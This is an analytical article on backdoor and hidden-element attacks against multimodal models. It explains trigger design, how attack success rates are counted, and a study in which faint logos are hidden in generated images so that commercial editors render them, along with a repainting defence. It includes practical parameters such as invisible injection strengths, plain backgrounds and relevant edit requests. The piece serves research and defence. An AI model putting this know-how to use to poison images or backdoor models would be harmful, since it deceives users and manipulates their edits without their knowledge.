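# What makes a trigger effective in backdoor attacks on multimodal models

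## Triggers, hidden elements and how success is counted

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model, either during training or by changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The output or concept that the attacker wants from the model is called the target. Without the trigger, the model works about as well as one without a backdoor, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor.

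Early research on backdoors concerned image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of US road signs to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever a small sticker was on it. Its accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. They considered a customer who pays someone else to train a model and accepts it if it scores well enough on examples the customer has held back. A backdoored model can pass that check because those examples do not contain the trigger.

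Models that take both text and images give an attacker more places to put a trigger and more kinds of target to choose from. For example, a backdoored image-captioning model might add a fixed phrase whenever an image contains a small patch. Given a photograph of a dog on a beach, the model writes "a dog running on a beach". If the attacker pastes a small square of unusual pixels into the photograph, the caption still describes the dog but also includes the attacker's phrase.

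In *TrojVLM*, Lyu, Pang and colleagues (2024) built this attack on BLIP-2, an openly available model that captions images and answers questions about them. They trained it further on a mixture of ordinary examples and poisoned ones, which had the patch in the image and the phrase in the reference caption. One patch they describe is 20 by 20 pixels, under 1% of the area of a 224 by 224 image. Keeping the rest of the caption sensible was harder. With the usual training objective alone, the model's captions sometimes no longer matched the image and were nonsense or repeated the phrase, so they added a second objective to preserve the caption's original meaning.

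A fixed phrase is also easy to catch. In *Phantasia*, Tran and Nguyen (2026) passed the model's output through a filter that repeatedly deletes words whose removal makes a sentence more predictable. The share of outputs containing the phrase fell from 98.2% to 1.8%. The example is more useful for explaining what a backdoor is than for showing what the hardest attacks to detect look like.

### Three kinds of model

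The first kind of model turns texts and images into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent them. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for texts. Both encoders return embeddings of the same length, so an image can be compared with a text. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. A batch of N pairs has N × N possible matches between an image and a text. Training raises the similarity of the N true matches and lowers that of the N² − N false ones.

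The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. For embeddings u and v it is

$$
\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}
$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom divides out the lengths, so only direction counts. For the invented embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each embedding has length 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are perpendicular, the products cancel and the similarity is 0. A value of 1 means the same direction and −1 means the opposite one. CLIP scales every embedding to length 1 beforehand, so the top of the fraction alone gives the cosine similarity (*Generative Models*, 2026).

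CLIP can classify an image with no further training by embedding the names of the possible classes and picking the name whose embedding is most similar to the image's. A backdoor attacker can alter the encoder so that any image with the trigger gets an embedding close to the target class name's. The classifier then picks the target class whatever the image shows.

The second kind, the vision-language model, takes an image and a written prompt and returns text, such as a caption or an answer to a question. It usually has a vision encoder, a language model, and a connector that converts image features into a form the language model can use. An attacker does not need to change all three; Lyu and colleagues changed only the connector in BLIP-2. Developers often use a ready-made vision encoder, and tampering with a shared encoder can affect the models they build on it. LLaVA, another open vision-language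 model, uses CLIP's vision encoder.

The third kind, the instruction-based image editor, takes an image and a written instruction and returns a new image. An early example is *InstructPix2Pix* (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2022), which the survey *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024) credits as the first to learn edits from human instructions. An instruction describes a change, such as "Remove the hat", whereas older prompts described the finished picture, such as "A puppy with a hat and a smile". Users who write an instruction specify only the change and expect the editor to take the rest from the input image. The editor may therefore also keep something in that image that the user has not noticed.

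### An altered model or an altered input

Two attacks can look identical to the person who receives the output, and it is easy to run them together.

In a strict backdoor, the attacker has altered the model beforehand. The trigger is a feature of the input, such as a word or a patch, that the attacker has linked to the target inside the model. The same trigger has no special effect on the original model. Attackers usually create this link by poisoning the training data, but they can also do it without poisoning. In *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026), AI agents edited the weights of open vision-language models directly, with no training step, and the edited models responded to a faint visual trigger.

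Hidden-element injection leaves the image editor unchanged. Instead, someone places a hidden element in an image, such as a faint logo, intending that people overlook it but a model may still use it. When the user then makes an ordinary request, such as adding a car, the car can come out with the logo on it. *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned* (Sun, Hon and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened in a substantial share of the edits tested on two commercial editors.

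In hidden-element injection, the edit request plays the role of the trigger because it activates the hidden element, here a logo, which supplies the target. The attacker controls the logo, but it usually stays hidden when the request concerns something unrelated to it. Strictly speaking, there is no trigger, because nobody planted any behaviour in the editor for one to activate. An attacker using a strict backdoor can decide when to present the trigger, whereas here the attacker can only hope that an unsuspecting user writes a suitable request.

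It also changes where a defender should look. If the editor is sound, inspecting its weights or comparing them with a trusted copy will reveal nothing, so the defender has to deal with the image. With a strict backdoor, cleaning the image may remove a visual trigger, but the planted behaviour stays in the model and can be triggered again.

Hidden-element injection partly resembles the use of adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a model without a backdoor to make mistakes. Gu and colleagues distinguished these from backdoors by calling them "bugs in non-malicious models". An attacker typically computes an adversarial change to exploit a model's errors, and the result often looks like noise, whereas a hidden logo is a recognisable but very faint picture.

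Some attacks involve both kinds of alteration. An attacker can modify an image generator so that its pictures contain the faint mark, and a user can then take one of those pictures to an unaltered editor. Either of these two stages can fail, which matters a good deal for how success is counted.

### Counting successes

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tested inputs on which the attacker's target appears. In the captioning example, Lyu and colleagues count an output as a success if it contains the exact target phrase, so 999 such captions out of 1,000 give an ASR of 0.999. The test for success depends on the target. A refusal might have to match a set sentence word for word, while a logo in an edited picture needs a judge, often another model. Two ASRs based on different tests are hard to compare even when both are sound.

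ASR with the trigger means little without the ASR when the trigger is absent. For a backdoor that adds a strange phrase, the ASR without the trigger should be close to zero, since a clean captioning model would not produce the phrase. Other target outputs can occur without a backdoor. In the benchmark *BackdoorVLM* (2025), an unmodified LLaVA model complied with 35.6% of the harmful requests in one test without a trigger, so an attack that reached 40% on that test would have raised compliance by only 4.4 percentage points. The equivalent check for a hidden element is to send the same edit request with an unmarked copy of the image, because an image-editing model may add a famous logo to a product even without the hidden element.

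One remedy is to count only the inputs on which the target was absent to begin with. Dabholkar and colleagues do this, defining ASR by the inputs on which the trigger changes the model's behaviour to the targeted one. Imagine a moderation model that should flag 1,000 harmful images but wrongly passes 300 of them. A trigger that does nothing at all would score 30% if every image counted, and 0 out of 700 on their definition. (Their printed formula, read strictly, removes the 300 from the bottom of the fraction and leaves them in the top, which would give the useless trigger 43%. Presumably they remove them from both.)

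Clean performance is how well the backdoored model does its normal job on inputs without the trigger. It is compared with the original model's score on the same inputs, and a stealthy backdoor keeps the gap small. *BadCLIP++* (2026), a study of backdoors in CLIP-type encoders, uses clean accuracy and ASR as its two main measures. Captioning needs one more step because the quality of the triggered captions also matters. Lyu and colleagues delete the target phrase from those captions before scoring them.

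The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. In *BackdoorVLM*, 200 poisoned examples added to 20,000 clean ones count as roughly 1%. This figure counts only examples that pair the trigger with the changed answer. For some targets, it leaves out other specially prepared examples, which lack the trigger and train the model to behave normally without it. The rate can therefore understate how much of the data was specially prepared. It does not apply to backdoors made by editing weights.

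The denominator makes the biggest difference in two-stage attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a compromised generator produces 1,000 pictures and plants its mark in 600 of them, or 60%. Users edit all the pictures, and the mark becomes visible in 240 of the 600. Among marked pictures the success rate is 40%. Among all pictures it is 24%:

$$
0.60 \times 0.40 = 0.24
$$

Both figures are correct. The 40% is how often the editor brings out a mark that is present, and the 24% is how often the attack affects users of the generator. Sun and colleagues report the planting and rendering rates separately, so a reader has to multiply them to get a figure comparable to the 24%.

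The success rate falls further if the mark must also be hidden before the edit. If people could already see it in 80 of the 240 pictures, the attack was both successful and unnoticed in 160 cases, or 16%. The rate also depends on which edit requests are tested. If every request in the test concerned an object related to the mark, but only one in five does in daily use, and unrelated requests never make the mark appear, the 24% drops to 4.8%. Testing only related requests is a reasonable way to study the mechanism, but it gives a poor estimate of how often users would encounter the attack.

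An effective trigger, then, has to do several things at once. It should produce the target reliably when present, the target should seldom appear without it, and the model should otherwise keep working normally. In most attacks people should not notice anything either. Researchers have looked at a number of properties that might help or hinder this:

- visibility, meaning how far a mark stands out from the pixels around it;
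- surroundings, such as a plain wall or a crowded street behind the mark;
- relevance, the cosine similarity between the embedding of an edit instruction and that of the hidden element;
- closeness to the target, or how near the embedding of a triggered input lies to the embedding of what the attacker wants;
- size and spread, since a trigger can sit in one small patch or extend faintly over the whole image;
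- modality, meaning whether the trigger is in the text, in the image, or has a part in each (a bimodal trigger);
- ordinariness, which is high for a common word or an everyday object that a user might include by chance.

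## Hiding a mark in an image so that an editor still notices it

In the first of the two attacks that Sun and colleagues studied, the attacker runs a cheap or free website that generates images. A user asks it for a picture of a dog, and the site returns one with a Mercedes-Benz logo in the dark background, too faint for the user to notice. The user then takes the picture to a commercial editor they trust and asks for the dog to be driving a car. The car comes out with a Mercedes-Benz badge. The person who edits the picture may not be the one who visited the site, since people reuse generated pictures that others post online.

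The site hides the logo by shifting the colour of the pixels inside its outline by a small fixed amount. It also quietly adds to the user's request so that the generator leaves a large plain area for the logo. Image generators tend to fill the frame with detail, so the logo would otherwise often land on foliage or a crowd, where editors rarely detect it.

### How often the logo appeared

Sun and colleagues used six logos, four belonging to Apple, Mercedes-Benz, Chanel and McDonald's and two of their own design, a flower and Mount Fuji. For each logo, they took 100 pairs of requests from HQ-Edit, a dataset of image-editing instructions. One request in each pair generates the picture and the other edits it. Every edit request concerned something related to the logo, such as a car for Mercedes-Benz. They edited the marked pictures with Gemini 2.5 Flash and with GPT Image 1.5, then used Qwen3-VL,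 an open vision-language model, to check whether the logo was visible on the relevant object.

The logo appeared in 314 of 600 Gemini edits (52.3%) and 219 of 600 GPT edits (36.5%). Without the attack the average was 2.7%, so accidental logos explain very little of the result. The attack worked better with famous brands than with the two new designs. The marked pictures matched the user's original request almost as well as unmarked ones, as measured by CLIP embedding similarity, so a user would have little reason to be suspicious at that stage.

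The judge is a weak point because the study involved no human subjects, so no outside raters checked its verdicts. A judge that falsely detected a three-pointed star in every car grille would inflate the success rate, but it would also inflate the 2.7%, so the gap between the two is more trustworthy than either number alone. A smaller problem is that the attack combines a logo with a plain layout. If the comparison pictures had the generator's usual busy layout, the two sets differ in more than the logo. Still, an empty background alone seems unlikely to put a Mercedes star on a car.

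### Why redrawing a picture might bring out a faint logo

According to Sun and colleagues, the commercial editors in this study are autoregressive, meaning that they build a picture as a sequence of visual tokens (small encoded pieces of an image) and predict each token from the instruction, the input picture and the tokens so far. Ordinary photo software changes only the pixels a user selects, but these editors process and redraw the whole picture even when asked to add one car, including the apparently empty wall behind the dog. The faint logo is part of the input picture. Nothing in the input marks which parts the user can see, so the model may treat the logo, like the colour of the dog, as something the user wants.

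This is plausible, but they assert it without testing it. A test could compare an editor that redraws the whole picture with a similar one that changes only a selected area. They also contrast autoregressive models with diffusion models, which refine random noise step by step and which they expect to drop weak patterns.

Some editors that aren't autoregressive also redraw the whole image. *VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) uses two open editors, FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit, which start from noise and generate the entire output. At every step, they draw details from the source picture through attention, the mechanism that weighs which parts of the input to use. So if other editors really do lose faint marks, redrawing everything can't fully explain why autoregressive editors don't.

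Grebe and colleagues tried to protect people's photographs from unwanted edits by altering each colour value by at most 4 on the scale of 0 to 255. On one set of edits within an existing scene, this reduced FLUX.2's success rate from 78.7% to 0.7%, so a change that people barely see can have a very large effect on an edit. But they computed the changes with full access to the editor's weights and aimed only to disrupt the edit, whereas a plain logo has to steer it towards one particular result.

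Research on invisible watermarks, which are also faint changes to the pixels, gives a reason to expect the opposite of what happened to the logos. *On the Information-Theoretic Fragility of Robust Watermarking under Diffusion Editing* (2025) argues that editors that re-synthesise a picture can discard subtle signals that have little to do with what the picture shows.

Both accounts can be right, since the watermark has no meaning for the editor. A faint scatter of pixels does not help a model redraw a wall, whereas a famous logo probably appeared many times in its training data, together with the products that carry it. If so, redrawing lets the editor use a faint mark, but whether it does depends on what the mark depicts. The weaker results for the two new designs are consistent with this but do not prove it.

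### Surroundings

Sun and colleagues tested the effect of the background using the Mercedes-Benz logo and 100 pairs of requests in which the edit adds a car. They generated the first pictures twice, once with the plain layout and once without it, and added the logo to both sets at the same low strength. Gemini rendered the logo much more often when the background was plain.

They then compared the success rate with the Shannon entropy of each picture, which they use as a measure of visual complexity:

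$$
H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i
$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of pixels that have colour value $i$. A picture in a single colour has an entropy of 0 bits. If 90% of the pixels are white and 10% are black, the entropy is

$$
-(0.9\log_2 0.9+0.1\log_2 0.1)\approx 0.137+0.332\approx 0.47\text{ bits}
$$

Eight equally common colours give an entropy of 3 bits. Above about 3 bits, the success rate fell sharply and Gemini rarely rendered the logo.

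Their explanation is that the logo has to compete with the rest of the picture. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) found something similar in vision-language models. The test images contained two texts, one drawn in sharp contours and the other formed by soft shading. Six models missed almost all of the shading text. At low resolution, where neither people nor models could read the contour text, the models transcribed the shading text accurately. So they could read the shading text as long as nothing sharper competed with it. These models describe pictures and do not edit them, so the comparison with image editors is limited.

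Entropy is a rough measure of what seems to matter here, because it depends only on how common each colour is, not on where the colours are. A picture with a black left half and a white right half has 1 bit of entropy, and so does a fine chessboard, though a faint logo would be much harder to see on the chessboard. A smooth fade from black to white through 256 equally common greys has 8 bits, the maximum for a greyscale picture with that many levels, but it has no detail that would distract from a logo.

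The threshold may also be a problem for camera photographs. For example, a camera might add random grain with a standard deviation of 2 brightness levels to a uniform grey wall. If every level counts as a separate value, the grain raises the entropy from 0 to about 3 bits, though the wall still looks plain. The entropy also depends on how finely one groups the colours. The study used only generated images, so it is unclear whether the threshold of 3 would hold for photographs.

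A picture's overall entropy can also differ from the entropy of the area where the logo sits. A photograph with a crowd below and a clear sky above can have high entropy overall and still offer a good place to hide the logo. The plain-layout pictures also had smaller subjects and more free space for the new car, which might have helped a little by itself. These points don't cast doubt on the main finding, but a filter that treated every picture with entropy above 3 bits as safe would probably miss some marked ones.

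Plain backgrounds also make the logo easier for people to see. *Learning to Observe* (2019) notes that people see distortions such as noise much more easily on a textureless background than on a textured one. The foliage would hide the logo better from people, but the editor would probably fail to detect it there. The attacker therefore has to put the logo on a plain background, where people are most likely to spot it, and make it very faint.

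### Injection strength and visibility

Injection strength is the difference in RGB value between the logo's pixels and those around them. Next to a grey of (120, 120, 120), a logo at strength 2 could be (118, 118, 118), a difference of under 1% of the full range.

An average observer can see such a difference if it reaches the just-noticeable difference (JND), the smallest change perceptible under given viewing conditions. Researchers usually estimate the JND with a formula. The formula in *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (2024) accounts for people being less sensitive to changes in bright regions and in regions of high contrast. Sun and colleagues measured how much of each logo stayed below the JND.

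By this measure, all six logos were invisible at strengths 1 and 2 and consistently visible at 4 and above, with mixed results at 3. Success with Gemini rose with strength for nearly every logo. Famous logos already did moderately well at the low strengths, while the new designs needed a stronger signal. The Gemini tests used only strengths 1, 2, 5 and 10, so it is unknown how much an attacker would gain by going from 2 to 3.

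The attacker can therefore use only a narrow range of strengths. At strength 2 the logo passes for invisible and Gemini still renders it about half the time, which is why 2 is the default. Two levels higher, people should be able to see it.

The logos are "invisible" according to a calculation that was not checked with human viewers. A good monitor or a closer look might reveal some of the logos that the formula passes, and a recognisable shape may be easier to spot than the same amount of change without one. Anyone who suspected a picture could also raise its contrast in ordinary photo software, which would make a difference of 2 larger. But the attack works on people who suspect nothing, so I would not expect many users to do this.

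### Logo size

Smaller logos appeared less often in the edited pictures. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the number of pixels, since a smaller logo contributes less signal in total. A small logo might instead lose its outline when the editor encodes the picture as tokens. Their experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

A larger logo may be easier for people to see, though, even if its strength stays the same. *BBAND Index* (2020) models the visibility of banding, the false steps of colour that appear in smooth areas such as skies. In its model, once a step is long enough to notice, it becomes more visible as it gets longer. A faint logo on a plain background has much the same kind of edges.

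### Newer editors

Both editors in the study are now old. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, better known as Nano Banana, came out in August 2025, according to PetaPixel's *Google Reveals Mystery AI Image Model That Can Smartly Edit Photos* (2025). Sun and colleagues write "Gemini 2.5 Flash", but presumably mean this model. Google has since released Nano Banana Pro, Nano Banana 2 and, on 6 October 2026, Nano Banana 2.1. In September it also limited its 2.5 models to people already using them, which may make the Gemini half of the study hard for others to repeat. OpenAI released Images 2.5 on 8 September 2026 and Images 2.6 on 4 November, according to PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing*.

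No one appears to have published a test of hidden logos on any of these models. The newer ones are generally better editors, which could make them more or less vulnerable. In the benchmark *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026), GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst outscored GPT-Image-1.5 on 11 of 12 measures, and Nano Banana Pro outscored the original Nano Banana on all 12. PCQuest describes Images 2.5 as keeping more of what the user did not ask to change, so it might leave the faint logo in the background, where it does no harm. Business Today's *ChatGPT Images 2.6 is here* reports that OpenAI designed the latest version to keep products and brand details consistent over several edits, which might make it better at recognizing a brand from a faint hint.

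The closest evidence comes from Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026), in *Banana100*. They asked Nano Banana Pro to copy a picture exactly, then to copy each new copy, for 100 rounds. Each round left small flaws, often too faint to see, which grew into obvious noise after about 5 to 10 rounds. In related runs that added fruit to a table, the noise also spread to areas the instructions hadn't mentioned. Smaller tests with Nano Banana 2, FLUX.2 and Qwen Image Edit produced a similar build-up, though the noise looked different for each model.

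Newer editors can therefore carry faint patterns from one picture to the next and strengthen them. But those patterns came from the models themselves and took several rounds to become visible, whereas a hidden logo has to appear after one. Tang and colleagues also found that newly added objects sometimes looked cleaner than the background around them, while the logo attack needs the logo to carry over from the background to the new object. Perhaps a recognisable logo carries over more readily than meaningless noise, but nobody has compared the two in the same editor.

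### Repainting the background

Sun and colleagues defend against the attack by removing the conditions it needs. A defender does not know which logo to look for, and having a large multimodal model search every picture for anything suspicious would add a good deal of computation to editing. Before the picture goes to the editor, a segmentation model, which divides a picture into regions, finds the smooth background. An inpainting model, which fills in a chosen region, then repaints that background using a general clean-up instruction that mentions no logo.

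Repainting removes a logo that editing brings out, although both use a generative model. This is probably because an inpainting model normally fills the region using only its surroundings and the instruction, whereas the editor receives the logo as part of its input.

The defence counts as successful if the judge sees no logo afterwards. At strength 2 it succeeded in 87.4% of cases, and in the second scenario, where a poisoned generator plants the logo by itself, it succeeded in 92.3%. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the judge looked at the repainted picture or the final edit. But the paper explains the low score for Apple by saying that the model may add this common logo without any hint, which makes sense only if the judge looked at the final edit.

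If so, the 87.4% includes many pictures on which the attack would have failed anyway. Without any defence, 47.7% of the Gemini edits showed no logo, so a defence that did nothing would have scored 47.7%. A more useful figure is the share of successful attacks that the defence prevented. The logo rate fell from 52.3% to 12.6%:

$$
\frac{52.3-12.6}{52.3}\approx 0.76
$$

A reduction of about three quarters is still a good result for a method that needs no knowledge of the logo. For the poisoned generator, the reduction is about 83%, since Gemini rendered the logo on 44.2% of the marked pictures without the defence and 7.7% with it, assuming both percentages refer to the same set of pictures.

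At strength 10, the defence's success rate fell to 81.4%, meaning that more edits still showed the logo. But more of them would have shown it without the defence, so the defence may have prevented a larger share of attacks than at lower strengths.

The main drawback is that the defence changes the user's background. Sun and colleagues checked quality by comparing the CLIP embeddings of the picture and the request, and the scores stayed close. But a photograph of someone's kitchen can match "a dog in a kitchen" equally well after the defence has replaced their wall. This matters less for generated pictures, which are the only kind they tested. Repainting could also damage an invisible watermark that identifies a picture as AI-generated. An attacker could also put a faint logo on a smooth object in the foreground, such as a shirt or car door, where a defence aimed at the background might leave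 it in place. Sun and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows about the defence and tries this.

### Compression and added noise

Compressing the picture or adding a little noise would take less computation and leave the user's background recognisable. Sun and colleagues mention earlier work that uses compression to remove fragile signals, but argue that their logo is different because it has a meaning. They did not test compression or noise.

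Mild JPEG compression would probably not remove the logo. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds the average brightness of each block. With the example table in the JPEG standard, the rounding step is 2 brightness levels, so a logo at strength 2 would shift each block inside it by one step. Its broad shape would survive even if its outline became rougher. Heavier compression could remove the difference in some blocks and exaggerate it in others.

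Adding noise has a similar weakness as a defence. If a logo covers 10,000 pixels and a defender adds random noise with a standard deviation of 10 levels to each, the noise hides a difference of 2 levels in any single pixel. But the average of the noise over the whole logo has a standard deviation of only 10/√10,000, or 0.1, so a model that combines information from many pixels could still detect the difference. This calculation doesn't show whether Gemini or GPT combines pixels well enough to recognise the shape.

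Evidence from watermarks also favours repainting. Designers build invisible watermarks to withstand ordinary processing, but *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) cites several studies in which regenerating the picture removed them. Asking the editor to clean the picture looks less promising, because noise still built up when Tang and colleagues added a denoising instruction to every request.

Testing added noise would be worthwhile even if noise made a poor defence, because it raises a plain picture's entropy well above 3 without adding objects or texture that could compete with the logo. If Gemini still rendered the logo about half the time, the drop in success above an entropy of 3 would have more to do with competing shapes than with the number of colours.

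## Measuring how relevant an edit instruction is to the hidden element

A plain background helps an editor detect a faint logo, but the user's request also affects whether the logo appears in the edited picture. Sun and colleagues hid a Mercedes-Benz logo in 100 generated pictures and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to add an object to each, testing six kinds: a mountain, a flower, a burger, a bag, a laptop and a car. The logo appeared in 45% of the car edits and 4% of the bag edits.

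They attribute this to relevance, arguing that a request for a car brings out the logo because the embeddings of the instruction and the logo have a high cosine similarity. The difference between cars and bags is convincing, but the explanation is harder to establish, partly because of how CLIP embeddings work and partly because of what the experiment left out.

### Calculating relevance

The first step is to encode the instruction and the logo as embeddings. In the version of CLIP that *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) used to score captions, each embedding has 512 numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic.

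Suppose the encoder returns (3, 4, 0) for the logo. The length of this embedding is 5, so dividing each number by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. Suppose also that the embeddings of "add a car" and "add a bag", scaled in the same way, are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The dot product then gives the cosine similarity directly:

$$
\text{car: } 0.6\times0.8+0.8\times0.6+0\times0=0.96
$$

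$$
\text{bag: } 0.6\times0+0.8\times0.6+0\times0.8=0.48
$$

People word the same request in different ways, so the next step is to average the similarities of the instructions in each category. If "park a car by the house" had the embedding (0.6, 0.64, 0.48), its similarity to the logo would be 0.872, and the average for the two car instructions would be 0.916. The last step is to compare each category's average with its success rate. With these invented similarities, cars would have an average of 0.916 and a success rate of 45%, and bags 0.48 and 4%. Sun and colleagues don't spell out the averaging, but they compare whole categories, so they presumably did something similar.

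In practice, the cosine similarity between a text and an image is far below its maximum of 1. Hessel and colleagues generally saw values from about 0 to 0.4, and never a negative one. They multiply the cosine by 2.5 to spread the scores over a range of roughly 0 to 1. Other researchers skip this step, so published CLIP scores tend to be around either 0.3 or 0.75, as *Faster Diffusion* (2023) points out. The multiplication doesn't change which of two instructions scores higher, but a reader who compares scores from two papers needs to know whether both used it.

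For their measure, Sun and colleagues cite *CLIPScore* by Hessel and colleagues, who had good evidence that the score works for captions. In one test, the true caption scored higher than a copy with one noun phrase changed, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", 87.2% of the time. The score worked less well on news captions, which require background knowledge.

Judging how relevant a logo is to a product also requires background knowledge. "Add a car" poorly describes a three-pointed star in a ring. If CLIP gives the two a high similarity, it is probably because its training data contained many pictures of the badge with text about cars. CLIP's success with literal captions is therefore only limited evidence that it can measure this kind of relevance.

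An instruction also differs from a caption because it specifies a change. "Add a car" and "remove the car" mention the same object, so CLIP may well give them similar embeddings, but only the first produces a new car that could carry the badge. The embedding of a longer request, such as one for a dog driving a car, also reflects the dog.

### The difference between cars and bags

With 100 pictures per object, chance could have moved either percentage by a fair amount. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit an observed share reasonably well:

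$$
\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}
$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is 100 and $z$ is 1.96. The interval is about 36% to 55% for cars and about 2% to 10% for bags. The two intervals are far apart, so chance in the choice of pictures is very unlikely to explain the difference. They don't cover other uncertainty, such as whether another logo would have given similar results.

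Gemini might also add a Mercedes-Benz badge to some cars without any hidden logo. Across all six logos in the main tests, the average rate without the attack was 2.7%. If that is a plain average for Gemini alone, the six rates add up to 16.2%. Apple had the highest rate, so the Mercedes-Benz rate can be at most half of that total, or 8.1%, which is well below 36%.

The 4% for bags is harder to interpret. A hidden logo may occasionally appear on an unrelated object, or the judge, Qwen3-VL, may have made a few mistakes. Editing unmarked copies of the same pictures would help show which explanation is right.

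The choice of pictures probably favoured cars. Sun and colleagues took the 100 starting scenes from pairs of requests in which the edit adds a car, then reused them for the other five objects. A car fits naturally into a street or a driveway. A bag or a laptop in the same scene might be small, leaving little room for a badge and little detail for the judge to examine. This could explain part of the elevenfold difference, but probably not all of it.

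The paper's text and captions appear to swap its two charts, one showing success by object and the other showing success against similarity. The 45% and 4% figures come from the text, so the swap doesn't affect them.

### Similarity or association

Sun and colleagues report that success rose with similarity, but they tested one logo with six categories, which gives only six data points. If similarity had nothing to do with success, the same category would still rank first on both measures one time in six. All six would rank in the same order by chance only 1 time in 720, but even that match wouldn't show that similarity caused the success.

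The main alternative explanation is that the editor associates the badge with cars, since its training images probably included many cars with the badge. When it draws a car and the input contains a trace of the badge's shape, it adds the badge without having to compare it with the instruction.

This is plausible because *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) found that image generators learn to reproduce patterns, such as logos, that recur in their training data, even when the prompt never mentions them. That attack changes the model's training, whereas Sun and colleagues did not modify the editor, but ordinary photographs of branded products repeat logos in much the same way.

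Association and CLIP similarity are hard to separate because commercial editors and CLIP were probably trained on much the same kind of data. Pictures that show the badge on cars would strengthen the association in the editor and also raise the similarity in CLIP. Relevance could then predict success quite well without causing it.

A simpler explanation is that only some objects have an obvious place for a badge. This would account for a low rate for mountains or burgers, but not for the result for bags, which often carry a maker's logo. On a bag, a fashion brand's logo would be more natural, so some kind of match between logo and object does seem to matter.

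### An image of the logo or its name

Sun and colleagues write that they converted the edit prompts and the "Mercedes-Benz" logo to CLIP embeddings. They don't name the version of CLIP or make clear whether they gave it a picture of the logo or the words "Mercedes-Benz". The type of input matters because text and image embeddings aren't evenly mixed in CLIP's embedding space.

In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared the average image embedding with the average text embedding for 5,000 captioned photographs. The two averages were 0.82 apart, where the greatest possible distance between two embeddings is 2. The image and text embeddings occupied separate regions with a clear gap between them.

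Embeddings within each region are fairly close together. The average cosine similarity was 0.51 between two randomly chosen texts and 0.47 between two randomly chosen images. So two unrelated captions usually score higher than a photograph and its own caption, which rarely score above 0.4. A relevance of 0.35 would therefore be high if Sun and colleagues compared the instruction with a picture of the logo, but low if they compared it with the logo's name.

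Liang and colleagues trace the gap to two causes. A neural network tends to put all its embeddings into a narrow cone, even before training, and CLIP's two encoders start with different cones. Training then keeps them apart. To test this, they trained one model from an ordinary start, which ended with a gap of 1.30, and another after almost closing the gap, which then grew from 0.04 to 0.75.

Other researchers think training plays a larger role in the gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes a simulation that removed the commonly proposed causes, including the different starting cones, and still ended with a gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists several more proposed causes, such as too little training and captions that leave out much of what the image shows. The cause remains disputed, but CLIP-style models still often have the gap, according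 to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026).

For measuring relevance, the effect of the gap is easier to work out than its cause. Let $x$ be the embedding of the logo's picture and $\mu$ the average of all the text embeddings. Each instruction's embedding is then $\mu$ plus a difference $d_j$ that is particular to that instruction, and its similarity to the logo is

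$$
x\cdot(\mu+d_j)=x\cdot\mu+x\cdot d_j
$$

For a given logo, the first term is the same for every instruction, so it can't change their order. If the first term is 0.20, and the second is 0.08 for "add a car" and 0.01 for "add a bag", the similarities are 0.28 and 0.21. The difference of 0.07 would be the same for any value of the first term.

Comparing different logos is less reliable because the first term can differ between them. Suppose the first term is only 0.15 for another logo, and the second term is 0.10 for that logo's own product. The similarity is 0.25, lower than the car's 0.28, even though this logo matches its product more closely on the term that depends on the instruction. Subtracting each logo's average similarity over a wide range of instructions would remove most of the problem.

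Closing the gap itself looks like a worse solution. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* reports that in two studies, closing it after training sometimes made the model perform worse. When Liang and colleagues shifted the embeddings, the best setting for each of five tasks improved accuracy by 0.07 to 2.35 percentage points, but it widened the gap for some tasks and narrowed it for others.

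### When cosine similarity is arbitrary

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) makes a more basic criticism, using simple recommender models that predict how much a user will like an item from the dot product of the user's and the item's embeddings. In one common type, multiplying a dimension of every item's embedding by some number and dividing the same dimension of every user's embedding by that number leaves all the predictions unchanged but can greatly change the cosine similarities.

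For example, take two films with the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user with (3, 2). The dot products predict scores of 5 and 1, and the cosine similarity between the films is 0. Now multiply the films' first number by 3 and divide the user's by 3. The films become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the user becomes (1, 2). The predicted scores are still 5 and 1, but the similarity between the films is now

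$$
\frac{3\times3+1\times(-1)}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}}=0.8
$$

Training doesn't favour either version, so the films' similarity could be 0 or 0.8. Steck and colleagues show that, in an extreme case, every item can have a similarity of 0 to every other item without changing the model's predictions.

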